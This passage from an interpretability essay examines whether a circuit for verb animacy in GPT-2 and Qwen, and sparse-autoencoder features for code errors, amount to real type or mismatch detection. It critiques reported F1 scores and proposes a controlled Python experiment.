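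Most of the important components are MLPs, ranging from the first layer to the late ones. The model's vectors already separate the two groups of verbs before the first layer, so the distinction begins as a property of the word. The first MLP prepares this distinction for later use, and later MLPs turn it into a preference for people or things. The attention heads seem mostly to carry information from the verb to the end of the phrase, and they attend to almost the same words in both sentences.

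The 20 highest-ranked connections have a strong causal effect. Removing them reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while removing any other set of 20 tested, from those ranked 21st to 200th, left it at 0.58 or above. The circuits transferred unevenly to other sentences. With the same target nouns but beginnings from BLiMP, such as "Amanda was respected by some", they selected the right category in 95 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 33 per cent in Qwen. When the targets were also names instead of common nouns, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 5 to 52 per cent, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the full models. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuit they found for animacy is not the only one.

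These results do not show the model detecting a mismatch, because every sentence beginning in the experiment is plausible and ends before the noun that could clash with the verb. In terms of the small typed grammar, the circuit supplies the verb's requirement that the missing noun be animate, but the experiment never tests whether the model compares this requirement with an actual noun. The circuit can make "picture" improbable after "Amanda was respected by some" without any such comparison, just by raising the scores of nouns for people.

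The same circuit could still help detect violations. To test this, researchers could remove the 20 connections and give the model a complete mismatch, "The victim was examined by the storm". If the hidden states after "storm" no longer differed from those after a suitable noun in the way that nonsense differs from sense, the model would be using the verb's requirement to register the clash. Otherwise, it would have to register the clash in some other way.

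### Errors in program code

Type errors are clearly defined in program code. In Python, dividing the text "3" by 2 is a type error because division isn't defined for text. Dividing 3 by 0 also stops the program, but it isn't a type error because both values are numbers. A detector that responded to the first error but not the second would be much closer to a type check than anything found so far for English.

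In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues report features for errors in code, and others that track type signatures, which state the types a function accepts and returns. An online summary of the paper describes one feature that responds to errors in several programming languages but not to typos in ordinary text. This feature is therefore more specific than a response to anything improbable. But a feature that responded to every kind of bug would correspond to a general sense that something is wrong. It would be a type check only if it responded differently to type errors than to other bugs.

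The critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against using this feature to flag code errors, since it also responds to many other things. The label may fit only its strongest activations. A comment on the critique points out that removing such a feature would also harm whatever the model uses the weaker activations for. If features for grammatical violations behave the same way, this would explain why removing them so often changed the probability of good sentences.

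Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that predict whether Gemma 2 2B will solve a programming problem. The best predictor of failure identified 98.5 per cent of the failures, and 70.3 per cent of its predictions of failure were correct. They combine these figures into an F1 score of 0.821 and call the feature a reliable error detector.

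These figures are less impressive than they look. If about 70 per cent of the programs failed, a feature that flagged every program would catch all the failures, be right 70 per cent of the time and have an F1 score of 0.82. The AUC, which doesn't benefit from a high failure rate, was only about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng also found that the F1 score rose to 0.986 when they made the model choose its words more randomly, but that may only be because nearly all the programs then failed.

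The feature couldn't have detected a type error, because it was measured at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. A program counted as "incorrect" if it failed at least one of three tests, for any reason. At best, the feature registers that the model is likely to fail.

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) shows that edits that don't change what a program does can mislead models into adding the wrong type to it. Adding a suitable vector to the hidden states restored the right prediction, and vectors computed from Python also worked for TypeScript. So models have some representation of types that isn't tied to one language's notation. But type prediction, like the animacy circuit, supplies a missing category, and a model could do that without detecting when two categories clash.

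Code would nevertheless be a good place to look for a real type check, because it avoids most of the problems with English test sentences. A program can begin with `x = 3` or `x = "3"` and continue with `x / 2` or `x.upper()`, which capitalizes text. Two of the four combinations work and two produce errors. Each line appears in one working program and one faulty one, so the error can't be identified from either line alone. The experimenter could also add `x / 0` to test whether a candidate feature responds to failures that aren't type errors. The lines could be matched for output surprisal, and as many examples as needed could be labelled by running them.
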